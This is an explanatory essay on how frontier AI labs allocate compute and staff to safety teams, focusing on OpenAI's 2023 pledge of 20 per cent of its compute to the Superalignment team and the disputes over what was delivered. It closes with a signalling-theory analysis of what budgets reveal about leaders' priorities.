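# Compute and Staffing for AI Safety Teams, and What Employees Infer from Them

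## What safety teams are given, and who decides

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, employ safety teams, whose main task is to make those systems safe or test whether they are. Some teams work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people intend it to pursue. Others work on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, or test models for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks. The companies say publicly that this work matters, and their researchers can partly check that claim because they see some of what the teams receive. The teams' resources became a public controversy after OpenAI promised one team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, then dissolved the team within a year.

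A safety team needs people and compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. It also needs access to models, especially unreleased ones, and to information such as test results and launch dates. Most of the argument has been about compute, which executives at several labs describe as their tightest constraint.

### Why research needs chips

Researchers count compute in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in arithmetic operations. A job that occupies 1,000 chips for a week uses 168,000 chip-hours. Chips differ in power, so analysts convert them to equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic probably had at least a million by then. The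 estimates are tentative, though those for OpenAI rest on electricity figures the company disclosed. On those numbers, if a team kept the same quantity of chips through 2024 and 2025, its share of OpenAI's total would have fallen to one-seventeenth of what it was, so a compute share is hard to interpret without the total and the date.

Ideas in this field are usually claims about how a large model will behave, and researchers check them by training or running models. To test whether a change in training makes a model less likely to deceive its users, for example, a researcher has to train one copy with the change and one without, repeat both to rule out chance, and put all the copies through thousands of test conversations. The researcher then has to do it all again on a larger model, since results on small models do not always carry over. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*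 quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, making the general point that researchers "need a lot of chips" to try new ideas at a big enough scale.

In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, then at Google, photographed a board game in progress and asked Gemini, Google's main AI model, who was winning. Neither Gemini nor its rivals could tell. Dai wanted to build a model that could, but he concluded that he would never get the compute for it inside Google and left to found a company, as he recounts in The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg story. His project was capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. A safety researcher short of chips is in much the same position, although they can still work on theory and run experiments on small models.

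### The competing uses

A lab uses its chips for several purposes at once. A training run, which produces a new model, can occupy a large block of chips for weeks or months. Capabilities experiments are smaller trials of ideas that might improve the next model. Answering customers' questions with finished models also requires chips. Safety teams use the same chips for their own experiments and for testing models before release.

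Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that more compute goes to exploratory research than to training the final model. He was talking about the search for the next paradigm in AI and did not separate out safety. If he is right, a safety team at OpenAI competes for compute largely with other teams' experiments, within the same research budget.

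Customers are harder to compete with for compute because they pay. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a company video that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research; Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* covered the video somewhat derisively. At Google, the search business, the cloud business and DeepMind share the company's own chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that anything Google commits to a cloud customer is "sacrosanct". Six months later he told another interviewer that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on capacity even where that limits cloud sales, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). These remarks can both be true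 if Google sets aside DeepMind's share when it plans capacity two to three years ahead, then sells the rest under binding contracts. Pichai has explained DeepMind's priority by the need to build cutting-edge models, so it does not amount to first claim for safety work.

Researchers inside the company have no such contract. In 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, Dai said, and some people abandoned their work. A manager can revise an internal promise of compute when something more urgent turns up.

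The rental market has also given every chip a visible price, so companies now have to weigh an experiment that might lead nowhere against the known rent its chips could earn. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google. Musk has warned engineers there that they could be fired for wasting GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip).

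### How a lab divides its compute

The best-documented procedure at a leading lab is OpenAI's in 2023 and 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reconstructs it from the accounts of about half a dozen anonymous insiders. The company gave each team a compute budget and reassessed it every quarter. Between budget meetings, a team with a new project could ask senior executives for "flex" compute, which was chip capacity beyond its budget. The executives routinely refused requests from the Superalignment team, to which OpenAI had made the 20 per cent promise. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the answers, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

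The flex step matters because a budget drawn up in January can't provide for an experiment that a researcher thinks of in February, after a surprising result. A team that gets its budget but no flex can carry on with its planned work but has little room to follow up anything else.

By late 2025, OpenAI was ranking its research projects every one to two months. Chen told Core Memory that he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. The research organization has about 500 people, or fewer than two per project on average, so a low ranking affects specific people. Chen said the hardest part is telling people that the company cannot fund their project right now. He also said that researchers are creative about making backroom deals for GPUs, which suggests that the ranking does not fully determine who gets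 them. The ranking may feed into the quarterly budget or may have replaced it.

The executives who make these decisions also change, and an understanding that a safety team has reached with one of them may lapse when that person leaves. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that OpenAI's second-in-command, Fidji Simo, left in July 2026, and that the head of safety was among several senior people whose departures became public in a single week that August.

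Google has changed how it allocates compute. At Google Brain, one of its two former AI labs, each researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal market where the price moved with demand. Anna Goldie, who worked there, recalled teammates pooling their credits and using one another's during holidays or at night. A researcher could pursue an unfashionable idea with some credits and the help of friends. In 2023 Google merged Brain into DeepMind, which was more top-down. A pool for individual researchers still exists, according to Dai, but it shrinks whenever the company is training a large model, and people who want more compute now tend to propose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. Pichai told Cheeky Pint that he sets aside an hour a week for compute and can look up what each project and team is using.

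Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist at the interpretability company Goodfire, described a carrot and a stick for researchers at the top labs, in which those who join the big training run get compute and promotion and those who stay out get no chips. McGrath, Dai and Goldie all went on to start-ups, which gives them some reason to emphasize how constrained they were before. Google says in the same Star story that it has a rigorous process for sending compute to its most important priorities and balances the needs of current customers against long-term research. That does not contradict their account of constrained compute, and Pichai himself calls the company's supply acutely constrained.

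Teams led by senior researchers can lose compute too. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of the technology behind today's language models. According to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026), less than two years later he wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. If that can happen to a team under Shazeer, a cut to a safety team is, on its own, weak evidence that its managers care little about safety.

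Less is documented about how Anthropic and Meta divide chips among their own teams. The closest evidence about Meta concerns a shortage of tokens, the units of text by which companies meter a model's use. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta told staff to conserve tokens after Google limited Meta's use of Gemini models.

To see in detail how GPUs are allocated, one has to look at a smaller lab. Ai2 is a non-profit institute where about 150 researchers share thousands of GPUs, and its infrastructure engineers described their system in October 2026 in *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*. At any moment, researchers are requesting two to three times as many GPUs as the institute has, so at most half of what they want can run. Under the old system, users set a priority for each job. Soon every job that ran was labeled "high", and some users were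 running empty jobs to hold GPUs. Managers then reserved blocks of GPUs for important projects, but the blocks sat idle whenever those projects had nothing ready to run. Now leaders decide in advance what fraction of GPU time each research effort should get, managers divide their fraction among projects and people, and software applies the fractions as jobs arrive.

Ai2 is far smaller than OpenAI or Google and has no comparable product business, so its solution may not transfer, but its numbers are still useful for judging the others. When demand is two or three times supply, every team regularly has requests refused. Refusals would suggest that a safety team is a low priority only if it were refused more often than teams with comparable requests. Ai2's engineers also say that the change moved the argument about what a project deserves out of daily operations and into an open budgeting process.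 Colleagues on other teams can't make comparisons when a flex request is turned down in private.

### What staff can see

Employees can see some of the three resources more easily than others. The pattern below is partly an inference from the procedures above and will vary by company.

Staffing is the easiest resource to observe. Anyone can count the members of a safety team, notice an empty desk, and read a farewell message. But usually only the team's lead and the managers above know how many positions the team requested and didn't get. Researchers know exactly what access they have themselves, including whether they can open the unreleased model and whether anyone told them the launch date before the public heard it. They know much less about what other teams can open or have been told.

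Compute is the most opaque of these resources. An ordinary researcher sees a job waiting in a queue, or an experiment that the team has shelved. The team's lead sees the budget, the requests and the answers. Neither necessarily sees what other teams asked for and got, or the company's total, which they would need to work out their team's share. People in Pichai's position clearly do have the wider picture, as do Chen and Pachocki with their spreadsheet. Most members of a safety team therefore could not calculate the figure that outsiders argue about most, the percentage of their employer's compute that goes to safety. They can say that they were short of chips, but it is harder for them to know whether they were shorter than everyone else.

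### Schein on budgets

People still draw conclusions from partial views, and Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist at MIT, based a well-known account of culture on those conclusions. He used the term "embedding mechanism" for a way that leaders' conduct teaches staff what the organization values. *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (Schein and Schein, 2016) lists six primary ones: what leaders regularly pay attention to, measure and control; how they react to crises; how they allocate resources; how they coach and set an example; how they give out rewards and status; and how they recruit, promote and expel people.

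They argue that budgets reveal what leaders believe and assume, not just what they value. For example, a leader with a personal aversion to debt may reject plans that rely on borrowing and hold on to cash, and so miss investments that might have been good. Such beliefs also limit which options a leader notices. The way a leader draws up a budget is also revealing. Ken Olsen, the founder of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, had engineers and managers bring him proposals and budgets, and approved those that made sense, because he thought people gave their best only to projects they had themselves invented and sold.

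In Chen's account of OpenAI, this mechanism is close to a stated policy, since staff should learn the company's priorities both from what leaders tell them and "through the way that we allocate compute". Olsen's case suggests that staff will also learn from how compute is allocated, as well as from how much they get. Researchers at Google Brain could see from their credits that the company trusted their curiosity, up to a point, whereas researchers ranked by two executives can see roughly where they stand on the list.

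People can misread such a budget, though, as the example of the leader who hated debt shows. An employee who saw one expansion plan after another rejected might well conclude that the leader didn't want the company to grow. The employee would be right that a strong belief lay behind the refusals, but that belief was an aversion to debt.

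## OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its compute, and what was delivered

In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, which gave its staff a specific figure to judge it by. Ten months later it dissolved the team it had set up for this work, and people close to the team told a reporter that it had never received anything like that amount. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the promise, which it said had always covered safety work across the company. Much of the dispute concerns a few words in the original announcement and some simple arithmetic.

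### The wording of the pledge

The idea of a large, visible investment in alignment was several months old by then. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described its origins in an April 2026 New Yorker profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and TheZvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes their passages about the team. Altman had talked about endowing a prize, but in meetings in the spring of 2023 he stopped mentioning it and argued for an in-house team instead.

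The company introduced that team on 5 July in a blog post, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the post and would lead the team. They argued that existing alignment methods depend on human supervision, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise models much smarter than themselves. Their four-year plan was to build an automated researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work on aligning superintelligence.

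Leike and Sutskever stated the pledge twice in the post, in different words. In the opening paragraph, after naming the new team and its leaders, they wrote that OpenAI was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later they pledged the same fifth of the compute secured so far, this time "over the next four years", to the problem of aligning superintelligence. They then described the new Superalignment team as OpenAI's "chief basic research bet", called the problem critical to the company's mission, and wrote that "we expect many teams to contribute", both by developing new methods and by scaling them up to deployment.

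The post's opening paragraph gives the impression that the compute was for the team, but the rest of the post shows that it was for the problem of superintelligence alignment, which the team would lead on and others would help with. The post is clearer that the pledge did not cover other safety work. Leike and Sutskever wrote that the team's work came "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on other risks, such as misuse, disinformation and bias.

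The words "to date" limit the total to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding chips it acquired later. "Secured" is less precise. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told a court in 2026 that his company had supplied OpenAI with custom-built supercomputers and cloud computing (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). If OpenAI counted capacity that Microsoft had agreed to provide but had not yet switched on, the total was larger than the chips in use that July, and OpenAI could not have handed over a full fifth of it immediately. The post gives no schedule beyond the four years.

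Accounts of the pledge soon omitted these qualifications. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and said the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Three years later The Next Web still described the pledge as 20 per cent of the company's compute. Leike himself used the short version on the day of the announcement, when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", a remark that AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes. An employee who heard about the pledge informally from colleagues could easily have come to expect a fifth of all OpenAI's compute every year.

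OpenAI had reasons to publicize the promise. The post announcing it was also a job advertisement that urged successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch to it now, and part of the attraction was a supply of chips that few other employers could match. Farrow and Marantz put the value of the promised compute at potentially more than a billion dollars. Leike told them that the promise "was a pretty effective retention tool". His remark suggests that people stayed at OpenAI partly because of the promise, though it doesn't establish that Altman intended this. Those who stayed for that reason would have had the most reason to keep track of how much compute arrived.

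### What the team received in its first ten months

Kahn published the first detailed account in May 2024. His half a dozen sources all said that the team never got anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. This was the total named in the pledge, and it was smaller than what the company had by the time they spoke. The team's regular quarterly budget was far below 20 per cent of that total, and executives routinely refused its requests for flex compute on top of the budget.

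According to one of these sources, nobody gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1 or 2 per cent for the first three years and the bulk of the compute in the fourth. This is odd, because the team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, had written the announcement. Either they published the figure before agreeing with the other executives on what it committed the company to, or they did agree and never told the team. In both cases, nobody could point to an agreed schedule to show that the people who set the quarterly budget had fallen behind.

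OpenAI's refusals of the Superalignment team's flex requests are more significant than ordinary refusals at a lab that is short of chips, because the team was asking for additions to a budget already well below what the company had publicly promised. If the promised compute was to be delivered at a roughly even rate, the team was asking for compute that OpenAI had said it would provide.

In December 2023, the team released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising a superintelligence. But one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Nobody has published a list of the experiments the team had to drop, so it is hard to tell how much the shortage limited its work.

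Kahn's sources disagreed about when the problems with compute began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. The staff rebelled, the board reinstated Altman within days, and Sutskever gave up his board seat. He remained an employee but never went back to work, and after Thanksgiving he could not see the team's research or help direct it. Five sources said that the compute problems got worse after Sutskever's departure from the team, which had lost the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for its allocation.

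Another source disputed this account and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The two versions are compatible, since a shortage can exist from the start and then get worse, but they suggest different causes. If the shortage began in November, office politics may have caused it, because the team's co-leader had tried and failed to remove the chief executive. But if the team was already short of compute in the autumn, when its co-leader was chief scientist and sat on the board, the failed attempt can explain only why the shortage got worse. OpenAI would then have been under-delivering on its pledge when the team had the most influence it would ever have.

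### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike announced his resignation the next day. On 17 May, Leike explained his reasons in a series of posts on X, which CNN reported. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities" for some time and had reached a breaking point. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, he said. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute", he wrote, and the research was getting harder and harder to do.

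Leike's complaint was about more than compute. He wanted OpenAI to put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, confidentiality and the effects on society, and he worried that the company wasn't on course to get these problems right. His phrase "past few months" is consistent with the accounts of the five sources who told Kahn that the shortage grew worse after the board crisis. He didn't accuse the company in these posts of breaking a specific promise, and his word "sometimes" was milder than the language in most of the commentary that followed.

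Altman replied that he was very sad to see Leike go. He agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer reply, Altman and Greg Brockman put much more weight on testing models in development than on working out in theory how to make future ones safe. An executive with those research priorities might have withheld compute from the Superalignment team while sincerely believing that safety mattered. But Altman and Brockman published that reply only after Leike had left, and the priorities in it are hard to reconcile with an announcement in which OpenAI had called the team its chief research bet.

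OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. A spokesperson told CNN that OpenAI had begun breaking up the team in recent weeks, before the resignations became public, and that spreading the members across research groups would help it meet its superalignment goals. Within about ten days the company had formed a new safety committee, as Morris (2024) reported, and had begun training its next frontier model. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company has since broken up two more safety teams.

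Kahn's six sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both. OpenAI's exit agreements did allow it to take back equity that departing employees had already earned if they criticized the company, or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The risk of speaking to a reporter makes it less likely that the sources did so over a trivial grievance. But because they are anonymous, readers can't tell how many of them were in a position to know the team's share of compute.

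### What OpenAI told the senators

On 22 July 2024 five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman a letter with twelve questions about safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating.

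The senators cited both the original announcement and Kahn's story in a footnote, but they changed the wording of the pledge. They dropped the restriction to compute secured by July 2023, which made the promise much larger, and broadened its purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety, which made it easier to meet.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20 per cent of its compute to safety research over several years, NDTV (2024) reported. He also wrote that the company had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts throughout OpenAI, not just one team. He answered yes to the first question but avoided the one about the actual percentage, and OpenAI gave no figure for the compute it had used. The next day Altman posted on X that, as the company had said the previous July, at least 20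 per cent of its compute would go to safety work "across the entire company".

This differed slightly from what the company had said the previous July. The sentence about many teams supports Kwon on one point, since the pledge was never for the Superalignment team alone. But it doesn't support extending the pledge from superintelligence alignment to safety in general, because the same post lists work on the safety of current models separately, as something OpenAI was already doing. Altman's version also left out the July 2023 total and the time limit. Read literally, his statement promised a fifth of all OpenAI's compute indefinitely, far more than the original pledge, though for a much broader purpose.

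Critics accused OpenAI of rewriting its promise. One of them at first treated OpenAI's reply as a plain falsehood, but corrected himself after rereading the announcement, in which OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to the team. He still thought the company had violated the spirit of the commitment, because it had refused the team compute without offering any plan for when it would provide it. He conceded that, read literally, the commitment did not require OpenAI to deliver any of the compute until 2027.

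His corrected version fits the text better than either his first one or OpenAI's. Under it, OpenAI could also argue, though Kwon did not, that other teams were using the missing compute for superintelligence alignment. The Superalignment team's small share would then be weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had set up the team to lead this work and then repeatedly refused its requests for compute, and OpenAI has not named another group that was using the promised chips for the same purpose.

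### The accounts of 2026

For almost two years, the public evidence indicated only that the team had received much less than 20 per cent. Farrow and Marantz then reported that, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, its actual resources were between 1 and 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the company's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips.

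If that is right, the team had less computing power than its share of chips suggests. Suppose a chip in the old cluster did a third as much arithmetic per hour as a typical chip elsewhere in the company. A team with 2 per cent of the chips, all of them old, would then have had only about 0.7 per cent of the computing power. Experiments that needed a large model that ran badly on old hardware would also have been out of reach, however many old chips the team had. The researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. An innocent explanation is that a company training a frontier model will normally want its newest chips in one place for that job and will give smaller experiments what is left, which would have put the team on the same machines.

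The New Yorker's account is more specific than Kahn's and consistent with it, but it may not be independent confirmation, because the four people may overlap with Kahn's six. Someone who knew the team's budget exactly could still have misjudged the company's total and been wrong about the share by a factor of two. But the estimate of 1 or 2 per cent would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for the true share to have been 20 per cent.

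Leike complained about the missing compute to Mira Murati, one of the executives behind the decisions on flex compute. According to Farrow and Marantz, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

Murati's reported answer is hard to square with Kwon's letter. Both could have been right if she meant 20 per cent for the team and Kwon meant a smaller quantity for all safety work, but then she could more easily have told Leike that he had misunderstood and the compute was for the whole company. Instead, she apparently accepted his understanding of the promise and told him that OpenAI would not keep it. Researchers who study broken promises distinguish reneging, when an employer knowingly fails to deliver, from incongruence, when the two sides understood the promise differently. Murati's answer suggests reneging, while Kwon claimed something close to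 incongruence. Her answer is second-hand, however, from people who recalled the conversation about two years later.

TheZvi objects mainly that OpenAI came up with the promise itself, people acted on it, and they heard that it had never been realistic only when they asked for the compute. The objection is fair, but it leaves out that Sutskever and Leike signed the announcement. Both had a strong interest in promising a large share of compute, and Sutskever was senior enough to know how much the company could spare. But OpenAI published the post under its own name, so the promise bound Altman and Murati regardless of who drafted it.

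Some of these people testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the company's charitable mission to enrich insiders. Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team was looking for technical ways to keep "unbelievably powerful AI" controlled and safe, and that this was the most important work for the long term. He also recalled that after a success in 2017, years before the team ran short of chips, the founders realized they would "need a big computer", which led them to discuss for-profit structures that could pay for one.

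Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, another of OpenAI's safety teams, was the witness whom lawyers questioned about compute. She said that she had seen the company turn from research towards commercial products, and that she left when it dissolved her team. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that on cross-examination she was asked whether she understood that developing AI takes massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That may be true of the policy questions her team worked on, but Leike and Sutskever's whole plan for alignment depended on large quantities of compute.

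Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, gave OpenAI's side some support in court. He said that other teams were doing some of the research that the two dissolved teams had done (The Verge Today, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). He described a safety systems team that builds guardrails and runs evaluations, an alignment team, a preparedness team, a team that writes the specification for how models should behave, and others that carry out investigations. All of these teams could count towards a company-wide 20 per cent, but few of them work mainly on controlling superintelligence.

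The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI settled nothing about the compute pledge. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk supported the plans for a for-profit arm and then sued too late. Musk said he would appeal.

### What 20 per cent amounts to

The share of OpenAI's compute that the promise represents depends heavily on how fast the company grows, because a fixed quantity of chips becomes a smaller share of the total every year. The following example assumes that the compute OpenAI had "secured" in July 2023 was the set of chips it could already use, and it counts the work those chips can do in a year as one unit. It also assumes that the company uses one unit in the first year of the pledge and triples its use each year after that, to 3, 9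 and 27 units, for a total of 40 units over four years. Finally, it assumes that the old chips stay in service throughout and that a unit of work counts the same whichever chips do it.

If OpenAI meant to set aside a fifth of its July 2023 chips and keep them running for four years, it promised 0.2 units a year, or 0.8 in total. If it meant a fifth of one year's compute, spread evenly over four years, it promised 0.05 units a year, or 0.2 in total. The table shows both amounts as a share of all the compute OpenAI would use. The last row shows the popular interpretation, a fifth of all compute every year, which comes to 8 units.

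| What OpenAI promised | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the July 2023 chips, running for four years | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| A fifth of one year's compute, spread over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the example, the popular version of the promise is ten times as large as a fifth of the July 2023 chips running for four years, and forty times as large as a fifth of one year's compute. People who agreed that OpenAI had promised "20 per cent" could therefore have expected very different amounts. OpenAI's compute has probably grown faster than the example assumes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips grew about fourfold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. At that rate, a fifth of the July 2023 chips would fall to about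 0.3 per cent of the company's compute use in the fourth year.

Under all three versions, the team would receive at least 5 per cent in its first year, the only year it existed. The reported 1 to 2 per cent is a fifth to two-fifths of that minimum, and a twentieth to a tenth of what 20 per cent of the chips would have provided. Growth in OpenAI's compute during the year narrows the gap a little. If the total had doubled by the time the four people were describing, 2 per cent of it would equal 4 per cent of the July 2023 total, which is close to the lowest version of the promise but still below it. If the compute was meant to be delivered at an even rate, OpenAI was therefore behind on what it had promised the team.

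OpenAI could still have caught up by giving the team a small, constant share of its compute as the company grew. In the example, 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute in each of the four years adds up to 0.8 units, which equals a fifth of the original chips running for the whole period. Half a per cent a year is enough to cover a fifth of those chips running for one year. The share that the team reportedly had, if kept constant, would therefore have met the smaller version of the pledge in full and at least half of the more generous one. Two-thirds of the compute would have arrived in the final year.

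These figures also make Murati's reported answer easier to understand. Providing a fifth of the chips in the first year would have meant taking one in five away from training and products when the company was already short of them. By the fourth year, giving up the same number of chips would have had little effect. Prompt delivery was the unrealistic part, and OpenAI could have said so in July 2023 by publishing a schedule.

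OpenAI's company-wide version is easier still to satisfy. Over four years the pledge comes to between 0.5 and 2 per cent of everything the company uses, and on Kwon's reading OpenAI can count evaluations, guardrails and work on the alignment of current models, as well as research on superintelligence. A lab that tests its models seriously might well use that much compute anyway. Kwon's statement that OpenAI was upholding the commitment may therefore have been true, but on his reading the commitment would have required little extra of the company. Altman's version, which isn't limited to compute secured by July 2023, would be a constraint. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it meets that version, because it has not published its total compute or what it counts as safety.

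There is a good argument that Leike and Sutskever expected the compute to come late. Their plan called for building an automated researcher first and then using vast amounts of compute to put it to work, so they would have needed most of the chips in the third and fourth years. A small first-year budget would fit that plan. The refused flex requests fit it less well, since the team evidently had uses for more chips straight away, and Kahn's source said that nobody had told the team about any such schedule. If Murati had been following one, she would also have told Leike to wait, but she reportedly told him to stop asking. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, with more than three of the four years left.

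## The view that allocation shows what leaders value

People who left OpenAI's safety teams, and many who followed the story from outside, concluded that the company's leaders cared less about safety than they had said. They reasoned that when a lab is short of chips, any it gives a safety team must come from some other use. A chief executive can make a speech about the dangers of AI and give up almost nothing, but one who gives a safety team 1,000 chips for a month has to accept a later model or a slower product. On this view, the way leaders allocate chips is better evidence of what they value than their speeches are.

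Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog TheZvi, applies the same test to more than compute. When OpenAI published a set of policy proposals in the spring of 2026, he wrote that he would not believe the company meant them until it spent real money and political capital on them, enough to risk antagonizing influential people. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, challenged OpenAI to "take costly actions to prove me wrong". A commenter on the post made the broader claim that each constraint on the company "works exactly until the moment it would actually bind".

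Executives accept much the same test when they defend themselves. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an exchange that October between Calvin and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin had listed ways Anthropic had sped AI up or weakened its own commitments, including compute deals worth $500 billion and heavy use of compute to accelerate AI research. Amodei called the compute items ordinary business and defended the company by listing decisions that he described as "pro-safety and commercially costly to us", including strict safeguards against biological weapons, the delay of a model called Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

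The items on Amodei's list, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, are mostly lost sales, delays and political trouble, and none is a share of compute for safety research. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gives another example from an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the company had delayed the main training of a recent model to allow for more security. A delay like that can be a large sacrifice for a lab without giving its safety team any more chips, so someone who judged leaders only by the safety team's budget would miss it.

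### Spence's condition

Economics has a stricter, more precise version of the everyday idea that costly actions reveal hidden qualities. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. The employer can see their education, which applicants choose and which takes time, effort and money. Spence used the term "signals" for characteristics, like education, that applicants can change.

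His critical assumption is that signalling costs less for more productive people. If education cost everyone the same, everyone facing the same wages would make the same choice, and the employer could learn nothing from it. A high cost therefore makes a signal informative only if the cost is higher for people who lack the quality.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A given amount of education, *y*, costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least a certain level of education, *y\**, is worth 2, so it pays them 2 and everyone else 1. Reaching *y\** therefore raises a worker's pay by 1, which makes it worthwhile for the less productive workers only if *y\** is below 1, and for the more productive only if *y\** is below 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the more productive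 workers reach it, and the employer's belief turns out to be correct. If *y\** is below 1, everyone reaches it, and if it is above 2, nobody does. Education makes no one more productive in this example, so it is useful to the employer only because of who chooses to get it.

### Whether compute meets the condition

In a lab the roles are reversed, because the staff are judging the leader. Compute passes Spence's test because giving it to safety research has a lower net cost for a leader who cares about safety. An hour on a chip has the same market price whatever the leader believes, but such a leader values the resulting research more, which offsets some of the lost revenue.

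Suppose each percentage point of compute a lab gives to safety research costs it $50 million a year in lost revenue. A committed leader thinks the research from each point is worth $25 million a year, and an indifferent one thinks it is worth nothing. Staff decide that a leader is committed if the safety share reaches some threshold. A reputation for commitment makes hiring easier, which is worth $250 million a year to either leader. The indifferent leader will then meet any threshold up to 5 per cent, and the committed one any threshold up to 10 per cent. Staff can tell the two apart only if their threshold is between 5 and 10 per cent. The table shows how this range moves when the assumptions change.

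| Situation | Revenue lost per point | Research value per point, to a committed leader | Value of the reputation | Indifferent leader gives up to | Committed leader gives up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $50m | $25m | $250m | 5% | 10% |
| Chips are scarcer | $100m | $25m | $250m | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Reputation is worth more | $50m | $25m | $500m | 10% | 20% |
| Old chips with few other uses | $10m | $5m | $250m | 25% | 50% |

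The second row supports the people who think allocation is revealing. When chips are scarce, an indifferent leader gives up sooner, so staff can learn something from quite a small share. The range is narrow, though, and they could easily set their threshold in the wrong place. (A leader who valued the research at more than the lost revenue would fund it without any reward, and would be easier to recognize.)

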